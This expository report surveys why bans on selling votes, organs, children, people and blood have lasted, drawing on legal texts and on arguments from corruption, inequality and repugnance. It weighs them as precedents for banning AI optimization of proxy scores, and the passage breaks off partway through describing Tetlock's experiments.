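# Lasting bans on selling votes, organs, children and people, and whether they are precedents for banning AI optimization

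## What the bans forbid and what is being compared

Most countries forbid people to sell their votes, their kidneys, their children, or themselves. Many also discourage payment for blood, though fewer forbid it. *Anti-commodification rules* like these are laws or norms that forbid exchanging a thing for money, even if they allow people to do other things with it. Some have lasted for decades where a buyer and a seller could both have gained by breaking them. People would be similarly tempted to break a newer sort of rule, one that forbids AI systems to optimize for certain goals or to make certain decisions even when the results would seem better. Whether the old bans are useful precedents for the new ones depends on what the old bans forbid and why they have lasted.

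### The legal texts

Many laws ban each trade, and for each one a single text shows the pattern well. The main US federal offence of paying for votes comes from the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and now appears in the U.S. Code directly after *Poll taxes*. The U.S. Department of Justice explains what it covers in a 2017 manual for prosecutors. The US ban on buying organs comes from the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 and appears in the U.S. Code as *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023). Its key term is "valuable consideration", a legal term for money or its equivalent. The basic treaty on slavery is the League of Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1926), and for children it is the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2000). For blood there is only a recommendation at world level, *Utilization and supply of human blood and blood products* (1975),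 from the World Health Assembly, the body of member states that governs the World Health Organization (WHO).

| Case | Main text and date | Forbidden | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | U.S. Code, title 52, section 10307(c), from the Voting Rights Act, 6 August 1965 | Paying, offering to pay or accepting payment for voting or for registering to vote, where a federal candidate is on the ballot | Free rides to the polls, paid leave to vote and wages for campaign work, on the U.S. Department of Justice's reading |
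| Organs | U.S. Code, title 42, section 274e, from the National Organ Transplant Act, 19 October 1984 | Acquiring, receiving or transferring a human organ for transplant in return for "valuable consideration" | Donation, payment of medical costs, the donor's travel, housing and lost wages, and (since 2007) swaps between incompatible pairs |
| People | League of Nations, Slavery Convention, 25 September 1926 | Slavery and every act of the slave trade | Forced labour for public purposes and, for a transitional period, some private forced labour with pay |
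| Children | United Nations, Optional Protocol, 25 May 2000 | Transferring a child to another person for payment or any other consideration | Adoption that follows the international rules |
| Blood (a norm) | World Health Assembly, resolution 28.72, 29 May 1975 | Nothing: the resolution urges states to build services on unpaid donation | Paid donation, wherever national law permits it |

According to the Justice Department's manual, the clause on votes covers payment in anything with a monetary value, and courts have applied it to liquor, lottery chances and food stamps. Santa Cruz County's *Incentives for registering to vote or voting*, a notice from a Californian election office, warns that even cookies count. Offering something of value to induce people to vote is illegal, but making it easier for those who have already decided to vote, such as by giving them a ride to the polls, is lawful.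 Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone meant to influence a federal race. People have gone to prison for buying votes for sheriff or school board because a candidate for Congress was on the same ballot. A narrower offence, the U.S. Code's *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023), also covers paying people not to vote.

With organs, the hard part is deciding what counts as payment. The law forbids selling a kidney for money but allows trading one kidney for another. Suppose two patients each have a relative willing to give a kidney, but each patient's body would reject that relative's kidney. If each relative can give to the other patient, both patients get a transplant, and each family has received something very valuable in exchange for an organ. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded in *Legality of Alternative Organ Donation Practices Under 42 U.S.C. § 274e* that such exchanges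 do not violate the ban, and neither does a variant in which the relative gives to a stranger and the patient moves up the waiting list. Congress added an exemption for paired donation to the act in 2007.

The two treaties forbid less absolutely than their titles suggest. States that joined the Slavery Convention agreed to "prevent and suppress" the slave trade, but to abolish slavery only "progressively and as soon as possible". The protocol on children defines a sale very broadly but requires states to criminalize a narrower list of acts. The list covers handing over a child for sexual exploitation, forced labour or the transfer of the child's organs for profit, as well as improperly inducing consent to an adoption as an intermediary. A parent who takes money to give a child to a couple who want to raise it meets the definition of a sale, but that act is not clearly on the list.

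The resolution on blood is the only one of the five texts that argues mainly from medical risk. It cites the higher risk of disease in blood from paid donors and the harm to people who give too often because they are paid. It also expresses concern about private firms setting up commercial plasma collection in developing countries. In 2005 the Assembly went further and asked states to pass laws eliminating paid donation, except in limited cases of medical necessity and with the recipient's informed assent. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare quotes that request in *世界保健総会においてこれまで採択された血液関係の主な決議*, its list of the Assembly's main resolutions on blood.

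### Giving and selling

The legal scholar Margaret Radin calls a thing *market-inalienable* if its holder may give it away but may not sell it. A kidney is the standard example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Living Organ Donation and Valuable Consideration*, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 permits donation from living and dead donors but prohibits sale. A living donor may give a kidney to a relative or a stranger and be reimbursed for travel and lost wages, and the surgeon, hospital and courier may charge for their work, but no one may pay for the kidney itself.

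A vote is *fully inalienable*, meaning its holder may neither sell it nor give it away. A citizen who thinks her neighbour follows politics more closely cannot hand him her ballot to fill in as he likes, even for free. If he fills it in, he risks a charge of voting more than once, which carries the same maximum penalty as buying a vote. Courts have found gifts of votes harder to deal with than sales, which at least leave a payment as evidence. The Justice Department's manual describes a 1993 case in which a man got voters to sign their absentee ballot forms and then told them how to mark the ballots, or in a few cases marked them himself. A federal appeals court held that the words "votes more than once" were too vague to convict him. Seven years later, another appeals court remarked that the crime could exist whether or not the voter had consented.

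Legal freedom is fully inalienable too, as the 1926 convention's definition of slavery shows. Under it, a person is a slave if someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership" over them. The definition doesn't require payment, so someone who signed himself over to a master for free, out of gratitude or religious devotion, would still be a slave if the master used those powers.

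Children fit neither category neatly. Parents may give up a child for adoption under state supervision but may not take payment, so children seem market-inalienable. But a later slavery treaty, from 1956, also condemns delivering a child to another person for exploitation "whether for reward or not", so even giving a child away for that purpose is unlawful. Blood is straightforwardly market-inalienable where states follow the Assembly's advice.

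### What makes a ban durable

A *durable ban* is one that stays in law for decades, that people mostly obey, and that holds even when breaking it would be profitable. The third condition matters because a law against selling something nobody wants to buy could last for centuries without helping us understand how a rule survives temptation. The cases differ on all three conditions.

The ban on slavery has the strongest record of staying in law. The law professor Jean Allain points out in *Slavery Convention*, an introductory note for the United Nations, that the 1926 definition reappears in substance in the 1956 treaty and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. The 1956 treaty also stopped allowing countries time to abolish slavery. The US offence of paying for votes dates back at least to a 1925 act. The organ ban is more than forty years old, and Congress has amended it without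 ever permitting a sale. The protocol on children took force only in January 2002. The United Nations has counted 176 parties to it, so it is widely accepted but has not yet been tested for long. Blood is the exception, since the recommendation on it was never law.

Whether a ban stays in law is a separate question from whether people obey it. *Vote Buying* (Joseph and Vashchanka, 2022), a guide for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, reports that 91.7 per cent of countries banned the practice as of 2020. It also cites surveys in which a third of voters in Bulgaria, Indonesia, Kenya and the Philippines said that someone had offered them cash, food or other goods for their vote. Not every offer ends in a sale, but the surveys probably undercount offers because, as the guide notes, people tend not to admit to something illegal. Whatever the exact number, the ban passes the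 test of staying in law but fails the test of obedience, at least in those four countries.

By contrast, the norm on blood is weak as law, yet unpaid volunteers now give more than 85 per cent of the world's blood donations. That figure comes from *Voluntary Donations Now Account for More Than 85% of Global Blood Collections* (2026), a summary of WHO data from 168 countries by AABB, an association of blood banks. The share varies widely by country. WHO's *Blood safety and availability* (2026) reports that 80 countries get over 90 per cent of their blood from unpaid volunteers, while 59 get more than half from paid donors or from "family/replacement" donors, relatives who give blood to make up for what a patient uses. These figures cover blood donations, and we can infer little from them about the separate trade in plasma.

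The bans also differ in how much people stand to gain by breaking them. Slavery was enormously profitable, and Allain cites an estimate that 12.5 million people were taken from Africa between 1501 and 1866, most of them for sugar plantations. WHO's *Human organ and tissue transplantation*, a resolution that condemns the buying of body parts, aims to prevent harms including organ trafficking and "transplant tourism", neither of which would exist without patients ready to pay. The preamble to the protocol on children refers to a significant and increasing international traffic in children. The gain from buying votes is less certain. Joseph and Vashchanka describe candidates who hire local brokers to pay voters, cannot check what the brokers do, and lose part of the money to them. If buying votes is a poor investment, the ban on it faces less pressure than it seems to, and its survival counts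 for less as evidence.

### A price and a score

*AI optimization* means using an AI system to find the actions or decisions that raise a measured score. The score is usually a *proxy*, which stands in for something people value but find hard to measure. Full optimization picks the highest-scoring decision open to an organisation, which may not be the decision that best achieves what people value. A *ban on AI optimization* forbids this use of AI for a named goal or decision, however much it would improve the score.

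A warehouse company might have to dismiss 20 of its 400 packers. It could use a model trained on records of their speed, errors and absences to predict how many parcels each will handle next year, and let the system pick the 20 with the lowest predictions. This predicted output is the score, a proxy for a packer's worth to the company, which also includes things no scanner records, such as calming an angry driver or showing a newcomer how the belt jams. If the law barred any system from choosing whom to dismiss by predicted output, the company could not use the system's list, even if doing so were certain to make the warehouse faster. It could still dismiss 20 people, but a manager would have to choose them. The ban on selling kidneys similarly forbids one way of obtaining a kidney but leaves the transplant lawful.

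This report compares the two kinds of ban because a price and a score both turn a good into one number to be raised. Once a kidney has a price, a rich patient and a poor one differ only in what they can offer, and their relative need is ignored unless someone makes a point of considering it. The Justice Department's manual gives a similar reason for banning vote buying, which is that choosing the nation's leaders could otherwise degenerate into a "spending contest". Once each of the 400 packers has a predicted output, they can be ranked, and the ranking seems to settle who is dismissed. Each ban rules out pursuing gains in the number. A tax on kidney sales would not, because a buyer could pay it and go ahead, and neither would a minimum accuracy for the dismissal model, because a better model would meet it.

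Prices and scores are not entirely alike. Two people normally have to agree on a price, but an employer can score 400 packers without asking any of them. Money can also buy nearly everything, while a parcel count is useful mainly to someone who ships parcels.

How strong a precedent the older bans set depends on why they last, and there are three main explanations. One is that they protect something real that payment would damage. For example, offering payment may cause *crowding out*, a fall in unpaid giving, as when volunteers stop coming to a blood service that has begun to pay. A less flattering explanation is that the bans last through disgust and habit, whether or not they protect anything. The economist Alvin Roth calls the exchanges they target *repugnant transactions*, which some people want to make and others want to stop, though the exchange does not directly harm those who object.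 The third explanation is that bans last where they are hard to break. Elsewhere there is *leakage*, in which a forbidden trade moves to another place or takes another form or name. A patient may fly abroad to buy a kidney, for example, or a campaign may pay voters and record the money as wages for campaign work. The Justice Department's manual cites a 1984 appeal in which the judges upheld a conviction because the jury could reasonably infer that such "wages" were for votes.

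## The view that the bans last because they protect something real

If the bans last because they protect something real, selling votes, kidneys, children or people must damage something worth keeping. Defenders of the bans disagree about what that is. In *What Money Can't Buy*, the philosopher Michael Sandel (1998) distinguishes two objections. The *corruption argument* is that payment degrades certain things, or the way people treat them, even when the deal is fair. The argument from coercion is that poverty can force people to sell. It belongs to a wider *inequality argument*, that sales let wealth or desperation decide matters they shouldn't. The corruption and inequality arguments support different bans and have different weaknesses. Neither is enough to explain why a ban would last, since governments repeal good laws too.

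### How payment might corrupt a good

The political theorist Michael Walzer gave one of the best-known versions of this view in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He observed that every society has *blocked exchanges*, things that money may not buy. His examples include human beings, political power, criminal justice, exemption from military service or jury duty, and prizes and honours. In his theory, the members of a society share an understanding of what each kind of good is for, and that understanding determines who should have it. If medical care is for healing, it should go to the sick. Money has its proper sphere, where it buys things like shoes and washing machines. Blocked exchanges exist to stop it from also buying acquittals, offices and other people, which would let those who have money dominate those who don't.

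The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asked how people should value a good as well as who should have it. A price measures how much something is worth, but people also value things in different ways, such as loving a child, respecting a colleague or just using a hammer. One of her main examples, from a 1990 article that Sandel discusses, is the surrogacy contract, in which a woman agrees to bear a child and give it up for a fee. Anderson argues that pregnancy ought to promote an emotional bond with the child, and that the contract instead requires the woman to repress whatever love she comes to feel. On this view the contract would be wrong even if the woman fully understood the terms and didn't urgently need the money.

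Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, calls a possession *fungible* if its owner loses nothing when someone replaces it with its value in money, as with a banknote. She argues that people's bodily integrity, work, family and moral commitments are not fungible because they are part of who those people are, and that pricing them treats people as owners of a stock of detachable goods. Radin objects to this way of thinking even when nobody sells anything. For example, the jurist Richard Posner had argued that the law must prevent rape in order to protect the marriage market and secure property rights in women's persons. Radin also wants the law to punish rape, but she thinks that anyone who reaches this conclusion for Posner's reasons has misunderstood what rape is.

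Put together, the corruption argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some things call for a particular way of valuing them, as children call for love and votes for concern with the public good.
2. To buy or sell a thing is to treat it as interchangeable with anything else that costs the same.
3. When some people treat it that way, others start to, and the better way of valuing it becomes rare or disappears.
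4. That loss outweighs what buyers and sellers would gain.
5. The law should therefore forbid the sale.

Friendship is the clearest case of something that payment ruins. In *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, Sandel (2013) points out that people cannot buy friends, because a hired friend is not a real friend. Someone who pays a companion to come to lunch every Sunday may enjoy the company. But if the companion would stop coming when the money stopped, the buyer still doesn't have someone who wants to come, which is what he was after.

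A prize is harder to ruin by selling it, because the buyer can still benefit. A novelist who bribes the jury of a literary prize gets the medal without the honour, since the jury never judged her book the best. But as long as the bribe stays secret, she also gets the readers and the invitations, because everyone assumes she won fairly. She benefits from a reputation that honest winners built, and each bribe that is exposed makes the prize worth a little less to them.

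A ban is only needed where buyers can get what they want, so no country needs a law against buying friends. In the trades that countries do ban, buyers usually get what they want. As Sandel says, a bought kidney works if it is a good match. A bought vote counts, and a couple who buy a baby have a baby. Blood may be a partial exception, since the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that payment attracts donors whose blood is less safe. But in general, if these sales corrupt anything, it must be something that people outside the deal lose.

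The argument then depends on the premise that one person's way of valuing a thing spreads to others. Radin calls this the *domino theory*. Suppose a blood service starts paying fifty dollars a pint. A volunteer who used to think of her pint as a gift of life or health to a stranger may now think of it as a gift of fifty dollars and stop donating, even though she is still free to give.

Radin doesn't think that selling a thing always drives out its non-market version. People know what their houses would sell for and still love them as homes, and many people care about their work even though they are paid for it. She therefore wants to judge each case separately, asking how much it matters that a thing remain available outside the market and how likely a market is to prevent that. She thinks the risk is too great with babies. A baby industry would put prices on sex, eye colour, predicted IQ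 and predicted height. Parents who would never sell a child would estimate what theirs was worth, and children would wonder about their own price.

This is the strongest form of the corruption argument because it identifies a harm to people who never agreed to the sale. It is also a psychological prediction, which Radin supports with intuition. Her own examples of the home and the job show that prices and other kinds of value can coexist for a long time.

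### Whether the meaning of money is only a convention

Many people who dislike a sale object to what it expresses. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) gives the example of someone who starts offering money to a spouse. The offer suggests indifference, as though the payer's time mattered more than the spouse's, which seems reason enough not to make it. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski call such objections *semiotic* because they condemn a market for the attitude it communicates. In a 2015 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan described them as the most common class of objections to "markets in everything". According to Sparks's *Can’t Buy Me Love* (2017), critics have raised them against markets in sex, pornography, kidneys, surrogacy and blood, among other things.

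Brennan and Jaworski reject all of them in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015). They argue that the meaning of money is a social convention, so a payment that insults people in one culture need not insult them in another. They also say that if a society gives up a lot by keeping such a convention, that is a reason to condemn the convention and leave the market alone. The review of their later book *Markets without Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this as a question about opportunity cost.

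The argument is strongest for kidneys. Suppose that paying donors would save patients who now die waiting, and that the only thing wrong with payment is that it seems to express disrespect for the human body. Then patients are dying so that everyone else can keep attaching a particular meaning to payment. Brennan and Jaworski would say that people should learn to attach a different meaning to it.

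Several philosophers have replied. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that the symbolism of markets varies between cultures and matters less than the benefits markets bring. But he thinks many of the objections concern the seller's attitude towards the thing sold, regardless of what the sale symbolizes. For example, a man who sells his old dog to a laboratory because the vet's bills have become a nuisance would be treating his companion of twelve years as goods he no longer needs, even in a culture where such sales carried no stigma.

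The philosopher Booth instead looks for a message that does not depend on convention. As Jonker explains the proposal, accepting a market price for a good communicates that it can be compared with other things in the way the price implies. That may be true in every culture, but it seems a weak reason for a ban. Courts set damages for a lost hand and insurers publish what they will pay for one, and nobody takes this as a sign of disrespect. Rondel also argues that markets have some symbolic limits, and he denies that critics of commodification are only rationalizing disgust.

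Brennan and Jaworski seem right that symbolism alone cannot justify letting people die. But their argument does not refute the domino theory, which is about how a market would change the way people treat one another. They would probably accept this, since they allow regulation that protects third parties or prevents exploitation. Their own principles would give them a reason to restrict a market in babies if it made parents colder, so the disagreement would be about whether the evidence shows that it does.

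They may also underestimate how hard it is to change a convention. The word "dog" could have meant cat, but nobody can make it mean that by next week. A legislature could quickly legalize payment for kidneys, but donors and their families might keep finding the payment insulting for a generation. The insult would be real to them, and it could discourage some of them from donating.

Defenders of the corruption argument also have trouble with convention. Walzer derives the right way to treat a good from what it means in a particular society. Sandel points out that if the society begins to sell more things, we might conclude that their meaning has changed, which would leave the critic with no objection. The critic could instead claim that practices such as pregnancy have purposes fixed by nature, but many people will deny this. Sandel's solution is to reason by analogy from cases about which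 people already have firm views, and to revise those views when the comparison requires it. For example, he asks whether surrogacy is more like selling a baby or selling sperm, and ends up less comfortable with selling sperm than he was at the start.

### When money decides what it should not

A person can reject all talk of corruption and still want to ban some sales. The economist James Tobin accepted that buying and selling votes would benefit both sides of each deal, and remarked in "On Limiting the Domain of Inequality" (1970) that any good second-year graduate student could prove it. He opposed the trade anyway, because it would let the rich gain coercive power over the poor. Dimand (2003), in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, summarizes Tobin's wider programme as cash payments to the poor combined with an equal distribution, outside the market, of things essential to life. The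 idea is that inequality in holidays and furniture is tolerable if it does not extend to the things people need in order to live or to govern themselves.

Walzer had a similar worry about "desperate exchanges". In *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, which looks back at her earlier work, Radin counts this worry among the main accounts of wrongful commodification.

The philosopher Debra Satz gives the fullest version of this view in *Noxious Markets*, a draft chapter of a book she published in 2010. She argues that people find a market disturbing because of one or more of four features, which a market in almost anything could acquire. She rejects the idea that selling some goods corrupts their nature or social meaning.

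| Feature | What it means | Satz's example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | Someone affected lacks important knowledge, or depends on others to make the deal for her | Parents who hire out a child's labour |
| Vulnerability | One side is so needy that it will accept almost any terms | A very poor person who parts with an asset at a "fire sale" price |
| Extreme harm to individuals | The market leaves someone destitute or worse | A grain market in which some people cannot afford to eat |
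| Extreme harm to society | The market undermines people's standing as equals | A market in votes |

A high score on one feature can be enough to make a market noxious. Satz applies the scheme to "blood diamonds", which armed groups sell to pay for civil wars. People object to this trade because it prolongs a war and because those who suffer most from the war have no say in the trade. Nobody objects on the grounds that diamonds are too precious to sell.

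The inequality argument is that certain things, such as political power or personal freedom, should not go to whoever can pay or be given up by whoever is desperate, and that a market in an unequal society will cause both. To justify a ban, a defender must also show that no milder measure would work. The state could, for example, inform ignorant sellers or give money to poor ones. Similarly, Sandel holds that the coercion objection gives no reason to oppose markets in a society where people bargain on fair terms.

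Satz replies that money cannot always make up for a harm. Giving cash to an adult who never went to school does not enable her to follow a trial as a juror. A ban can even widen people's choices, as with child labour. When many poor families send their children to work, the extra labour drives down adult wages until no poor family can live on what the parents earn, so parents who would rather keep their children at school cannot afford to. If the law stops all the families at once, adult wages can rise enough for these parents to choose school.

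Satz's case against slavery contracts also does not rely on the idea that selling a person is degrading in itself. John Stuart Mill thought that freedom could not include the freedom to give it up. Satz doubts this argument because every contract gives up some freedom, and she is willing to imagine a kind master with a contented slave. But a slavery contract needs a state to enforce it by catching the slave if he runs away. She argues that a society that values equality among its citizens will not use its power to place one of them entirely at the mercy of another, even if he once agreed to it.

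The philosopher Christopher Freiman defends legal vote selling against Tobin and Satz in *Vote Markets* (2014). He argues that the rich already have more political influence than the poor in democracies that ban the trade. If limits on campaign spending can reduce that influence, he says, limits on spending for votes should work at least as well, since the state could refuse to count votes bought above the limit. He also doubts that the offers would be irresistible. In a race for county commissioner in Dodge County, Georgia, that was decided by 31 votes out of about 11,000, two candidates bid against each other for votes, which still sold for only $20 to $40.

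Freiman admits that nobody has the evidence to settle the question, and he concludes only that the inequality argument is not decisive. But he does not address the problem that the people who set a spending limit on votes would owe their seats to votes bought under it, and those who paid for the votes would want the limit raised. The twenty-dollar price in Dodge County is unimpressive to sellers, but it also makes votes cheap for buyers.

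Radin raises a more serious difficulty, the *double bind*. If the government forbids someone from selling a kidney to pay off a debt, she still has the debt and has lost what she considered her best option. Those who gain from the ban may be people who would never have needed to sell anything. Yet allowing the sale may deepen the poverty and contempt that drove her to it. Radin would prefer to redistribute wealth and power. Until that happens, she accepts compromises she calls *incomplete commodification*, in which some payment is legal but restricted.

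The two arguments support some bans much more strongly than others. Satz's account strongly supports banning the sale of votes and people, because those trades damage equality among citizens in a way that neither information nor income would repair. On her account, the main problems with a kidney market seem to be vulnerability and perhaps weak agency, which call for the milder remedies first. Anyone who wants a permanent ban on selling kidneys, in rich and poor societies alike, probably needs the corruption argument as well.

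### From a good reason to a lasting ban

Even if a sale is wrong, it does not follow that the law should forbid it. Sandel acknowledges this, noting that a ban may do more harm than it prevents and that there may be better ways to discourage the practice. A sound ban may also fail to last. Its soundness explains its survival only if the harm it prevents somehow influences the people who could repeal it.

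Legislators, judges and voters might simply understand the reason for a ban. When would-be buyers and sellers ask for repeal, they would see what would be lost and refuse. We would then expect them to relax the ban where the reason does not apply. American kidney law fits this pattern, since Congress has exempted swaps between incompatible donor-patient pairs but has never allowed cash. The corruption argument supports drawing the line there because, as Sandel suggests, swaps can preserve the ethic of giving and avoid a mercenary attitude towards the body. But swaps also provoke less repugnance than sales do, and Alvin Roth designed kidney exchanges to get round that repugnance without asking whether it was justified. We would therefore expect the same exemption if the ban rested on disgust.

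People might also learn to ban a sale by allowing it and seeing the harm it does. During the American Civil War, the draft of 1863 let drafted men hire substitutes, and some advertised for them in newspapers, offering as much as $1,500. They could also buy an exemption from the government for a flat fee of $300, about a year's wages for a labourer, according to Sandel. The draft set off widespread protests, including deadly riots in New York. The next national draft, in 1917, allowed neither substitutes nor fees, so exemption from service had become one of Walzer's blocked exchanges.

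Later history fits this view less well. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973 and has hired its soldiers ever since. Sandel thinks an army of paid volunteers violates the same ideal of citizenship as hired substitutes, because in both cases citizens with money can leave a common duty to those who need the pay. By his standard, the country had a good reason to keep money out of military service but stopped doing so. He also describes an even weaker rule, a convention against recruiting mercenaries that the United Nations proposed in 1989. Nine years later, by his count, only ten countries had signed it, and two of them, Angola and Zaire, had already broken it.

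A defender could answer that Sandel's ideal of citizenship is mistaken, so those rules were never justified. The ideal may be mistaken, but if a defender gives that answer every time a ban fails, the explanation can't be tested. Walzer's version is especially vulnerable to this problem. If a ban's justification comes from how a society understands a good, then the ban loses its justification along with its support when people stop thinking the good is unfit for sale. Any ban that collapsed would then count as no longer justified, so no collapse could be evidence against the explanation.

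A fair test therefore requires deciding which bans are justified before checking which have survived. Satz's four features make this possible, since someone can score a market on them without knowing whether the ban lasted. A justified ban that collapsed would then count against the explanation, and so would an unjustified one that lasted. A single exception would refute the claim that bans last if and only if they are justified, but it would take several to refute the weaker claim that justified bans tend to last longer.

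Radin's work contains a possible example of an unjustified ban that lasted. She argues that in present conditions criminal laws against prostitution harm poor women who have few alternatives, and that the law should stop punishing the sale of sex but still forbid pimping and recruitment. Decades after she wrote, nearly every US state still treats the sale as a crime. People constantly break these laws, so they are not durable bans in the full sense, but they have stayed on the books without the justification Radin thinks a ban needs.

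Sandel's reason for banning the sale of votes also applies to campaign promises, which nobody bans. He asks why a citizen may not sell her vote for $500 but may cast it for the candidate who promises her a $500 tax cut. The source of the money doesn't justify the distinction, because a bribe comes out of private pockets and the tax cut comes out of public funds, which seems worse. A candidate may break a promise, but voters can allow for that, and many promises benefit a chosen group just as bribes do. Sandel concludes that both corrupt the ideal of voting for the common good. Freiman agrees that the two are alike but concludes that both should be legal, since hardly anyone would prosecute a farmer for voting in favour of farm subsidies. If they are right that the two are alike, the corruption argument cannot explain why almost every democracy forbids the bribe and none forbids the promise.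 The inequality argument explains this a little better, because everyone's taxes pay for the promise, while only the rich can afford many bribes.

People may also keep a ban because they believe in the reason for it, even if the reason is a bad one. Sandel gives the example of St Anne's, a women's college at Oxford, which in the 1970s forbade men to stay overnight. The older fellows objected on moral grounds but were embarrassed to say so, so they argued that the men would use hot water and wear out the mattresses. The college settled on a limit of three guests a week for each student, at fifty pence a night, and before long it dropped both the rule and the fee. The ban became negotiable once its defenders were no longer willing to give their real reason in public. Had they still been willing, they might have kept it for years.

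## The view that the bans last through disgust and habit

In 1998 Californians voted by 60 to 40 per cent to stop restaurants from serving horse meat. The law doesn't set hygiene standards for the meat or protect horses from cruelty. Californians may still kill a horse, and apparently may still sell it as pet food, as long as it isn't meant for people to eat. Roth (2007) writes in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* that many Californians don't want to eat horses and find it repugnant that anyone else should.

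If disgust alone can get a law passed and keep it in force, a ban's age is weak evidence that it protects anyone. Sceptics suspect that the ban on selling kidneys is such a law. In a 1998 article that Roth quotes, Janet Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues argued that the familiar objections to kidney sales are so weak that people must be using them to justify a repugnance they already feel. Suppose an opponent of sales says that sellers don't understand the operation. When a sceptic proposes testing their understanding, the opponent says that they are too poor to refuse the money. When the sceptic proposes letting only the well-off sell, the opponent appeals to the dignity of the body. The opponent may have three good reasons. But if people would oppose sales even after all their arguments had been refuted, a ban that rests on their opposition will last whether or not the arguments are good.

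### Repugnance as a constraint on markets

Roth, who designs markets, found that distaste for a transaction can limit a market's design as much as technology can. He and his colleagues helped Boston redesign its system for assigning children to public schools, which gave children priority at a school that an older sibling attended. One proposed procedure would have let two families swap priorities when each preferred the school where the other had priority. Both families would have gained and nobody would have paid anything, but Boston rejected the procedure because trading sibling priorities seemed inappropriate. Roth uses "repugnance" broadly, to include milder reactions such as finding a deal undignified or unprofessional.

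Roth compares the laws against kidney sales to a technical barrier. If surgeons could transplant pig kidneys into people, the shortage would end, but nobody thinks that pointing out how many lives this would save is enough to make it possible. Yet economists often argue for kidney sales as though explaining the benefits clearly would be enough to repeal the ban. Roth thought they should expect slow progress, and he declined to guess whether repeal or a medical breakthrough would come first.

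His example of nearly pure repugnance is dwarf tossing, a bar entertainment in which a large person pays to throw a small one. A regulator worried about injuries could require helmets and knee pads, but the law that Ontario's legislature considered in 2003 banned the activity entirely. When French towns banned it, a man who had earned his living by being thrown took his case to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. He argued that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The committee sided with France, partly on grounds of human dignity.

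Roth sorts objections to paying for things into three worries. Two, *objectification* by a price and *coercion* of the poor by a large payment, roughly match the corruption and inequality arguments. The third is a *slippery slope*, in which a harmless payment leads to harmful ones. If people could sell kidneys, lenders might accept them as collateral, or welfare offices might ask why an applicant with two healthy kidneys needed help. Roth doesn't dismiss these worries as excuses, and he notes that repugnance is often hard to separate from other reasons for a ban. But he also reports a reply from the medical literature that people once had similar fears about kidneys from living donors unrelated to the patient, and that these donors now make up a substantial share of all donors.

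The reactions also vary in ways the three worries do not easily explain. When Roth was writing, a woman in California or Massachusetts could sell her eggs for fertilization but could only donate them for research. The law punishes a purchasing agent who takes a kickback from a supplier, yet business travellers keep the frequent-flyer miles they earn on tickets their employers buy. Religious authorities also disagree. Pope John Paul II called any trade in organs morally unacceptable. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach held that someone who sells a kidney intending to save a life does a good deed, even if he would not have donated it. He added that the community should search its soul for letting anyone become so desperate.

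Roth's table of repugnant markets includes some trades that became repugnant and others that became more acceptable. Americans once bought and sold slaves openly, and many Europeans signed up for years of indentured servitude in exchange for passage across the Atlantic. Both trades are now illegal and widely abhorred. Lending at interest, by contrast, became more acceptable. In colonial America a court could imprison an insolvent debtor or sentence him to servitude, and legislators softened these bankruptcy penalties as servitude came to seem worse and debt more respectable.

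Roth's 2026 book *Moral Economics* returns to the subject and gives more attention to what bans need in order to work. In The New Bazaar's *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), a podcast interview about the book, he asks why it is so easy to buy drugs but so hard to hire a hitman. The United States treats drug dealers and contract killers much alike, imprisoning both for as long as it can. Yet contract killing is so rare that it does not appear in the national crime statistics, while heroin remains widely available. Roth answers that bans, like markets, need social support. He is willing to grant that heroin is immoral, as Reason's *Should You Be Allowed To Sell a Kidney?* also reports, but he argues that people cannot have a duty to eliminate what they are unable to eliminate. Supporters of a ban should therefore consider the harm that continues under it.

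If most voters find a trade disgusting, they can keep a law against it for a very long time. For people to obey the law as well, those who might otherwise buy or sell must also find the trade disgusting. Someone looking for a hitman has to ask around, and nearly everyone he asks will be appalled, whereas someone looking for heroin can ask people who already use it.

### Punishing people for considering a price

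Disgust would protect a ban especially well if it stopped people from examining the ban at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies *sacred values*, which a community treats as too important to weigh against ordinary ones such as money. Weighing the two against each other is called a *taboo trade-off*. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested how people respond to those who make such trade-offs.

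For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 127 students from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994 and selected 90 with consistent views: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and nine that were illegal or that many people reject. The nine included votes, organs, adoption rights for orphans, surrogacy and paying someone else to serve a prison sentence. The researchers combined the students' anger, their harsh judgements of anyone who would permit the deal and their wish to shun such people into an outrage score from 1 to 7. The average was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. The libertarians showed little outrage at either kind.

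The experimenters also asked the students how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious ballot measure to legalize the sale of adoption rights. They asked half the students before showing them the list of trades and half afterwards. Liberals averaged 4.35 if asked before and 5.68 if asked after, and conservatives averaged 4.48 and 5.46. Tetlock and colleagues call this *moral cleansing*. On their account, merely thinking about a taboo trade makes people feel tainted, and they want to show that they oppose it. But as they acknowledge, the list may instead have made the threat of such sales seem more real.

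In the second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In one version, Robert can spend a million dollars on saving Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and another dying child. The researchers call this second choice a *tragic trade-off* because both options involve something sacred. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he made it only after long thought.

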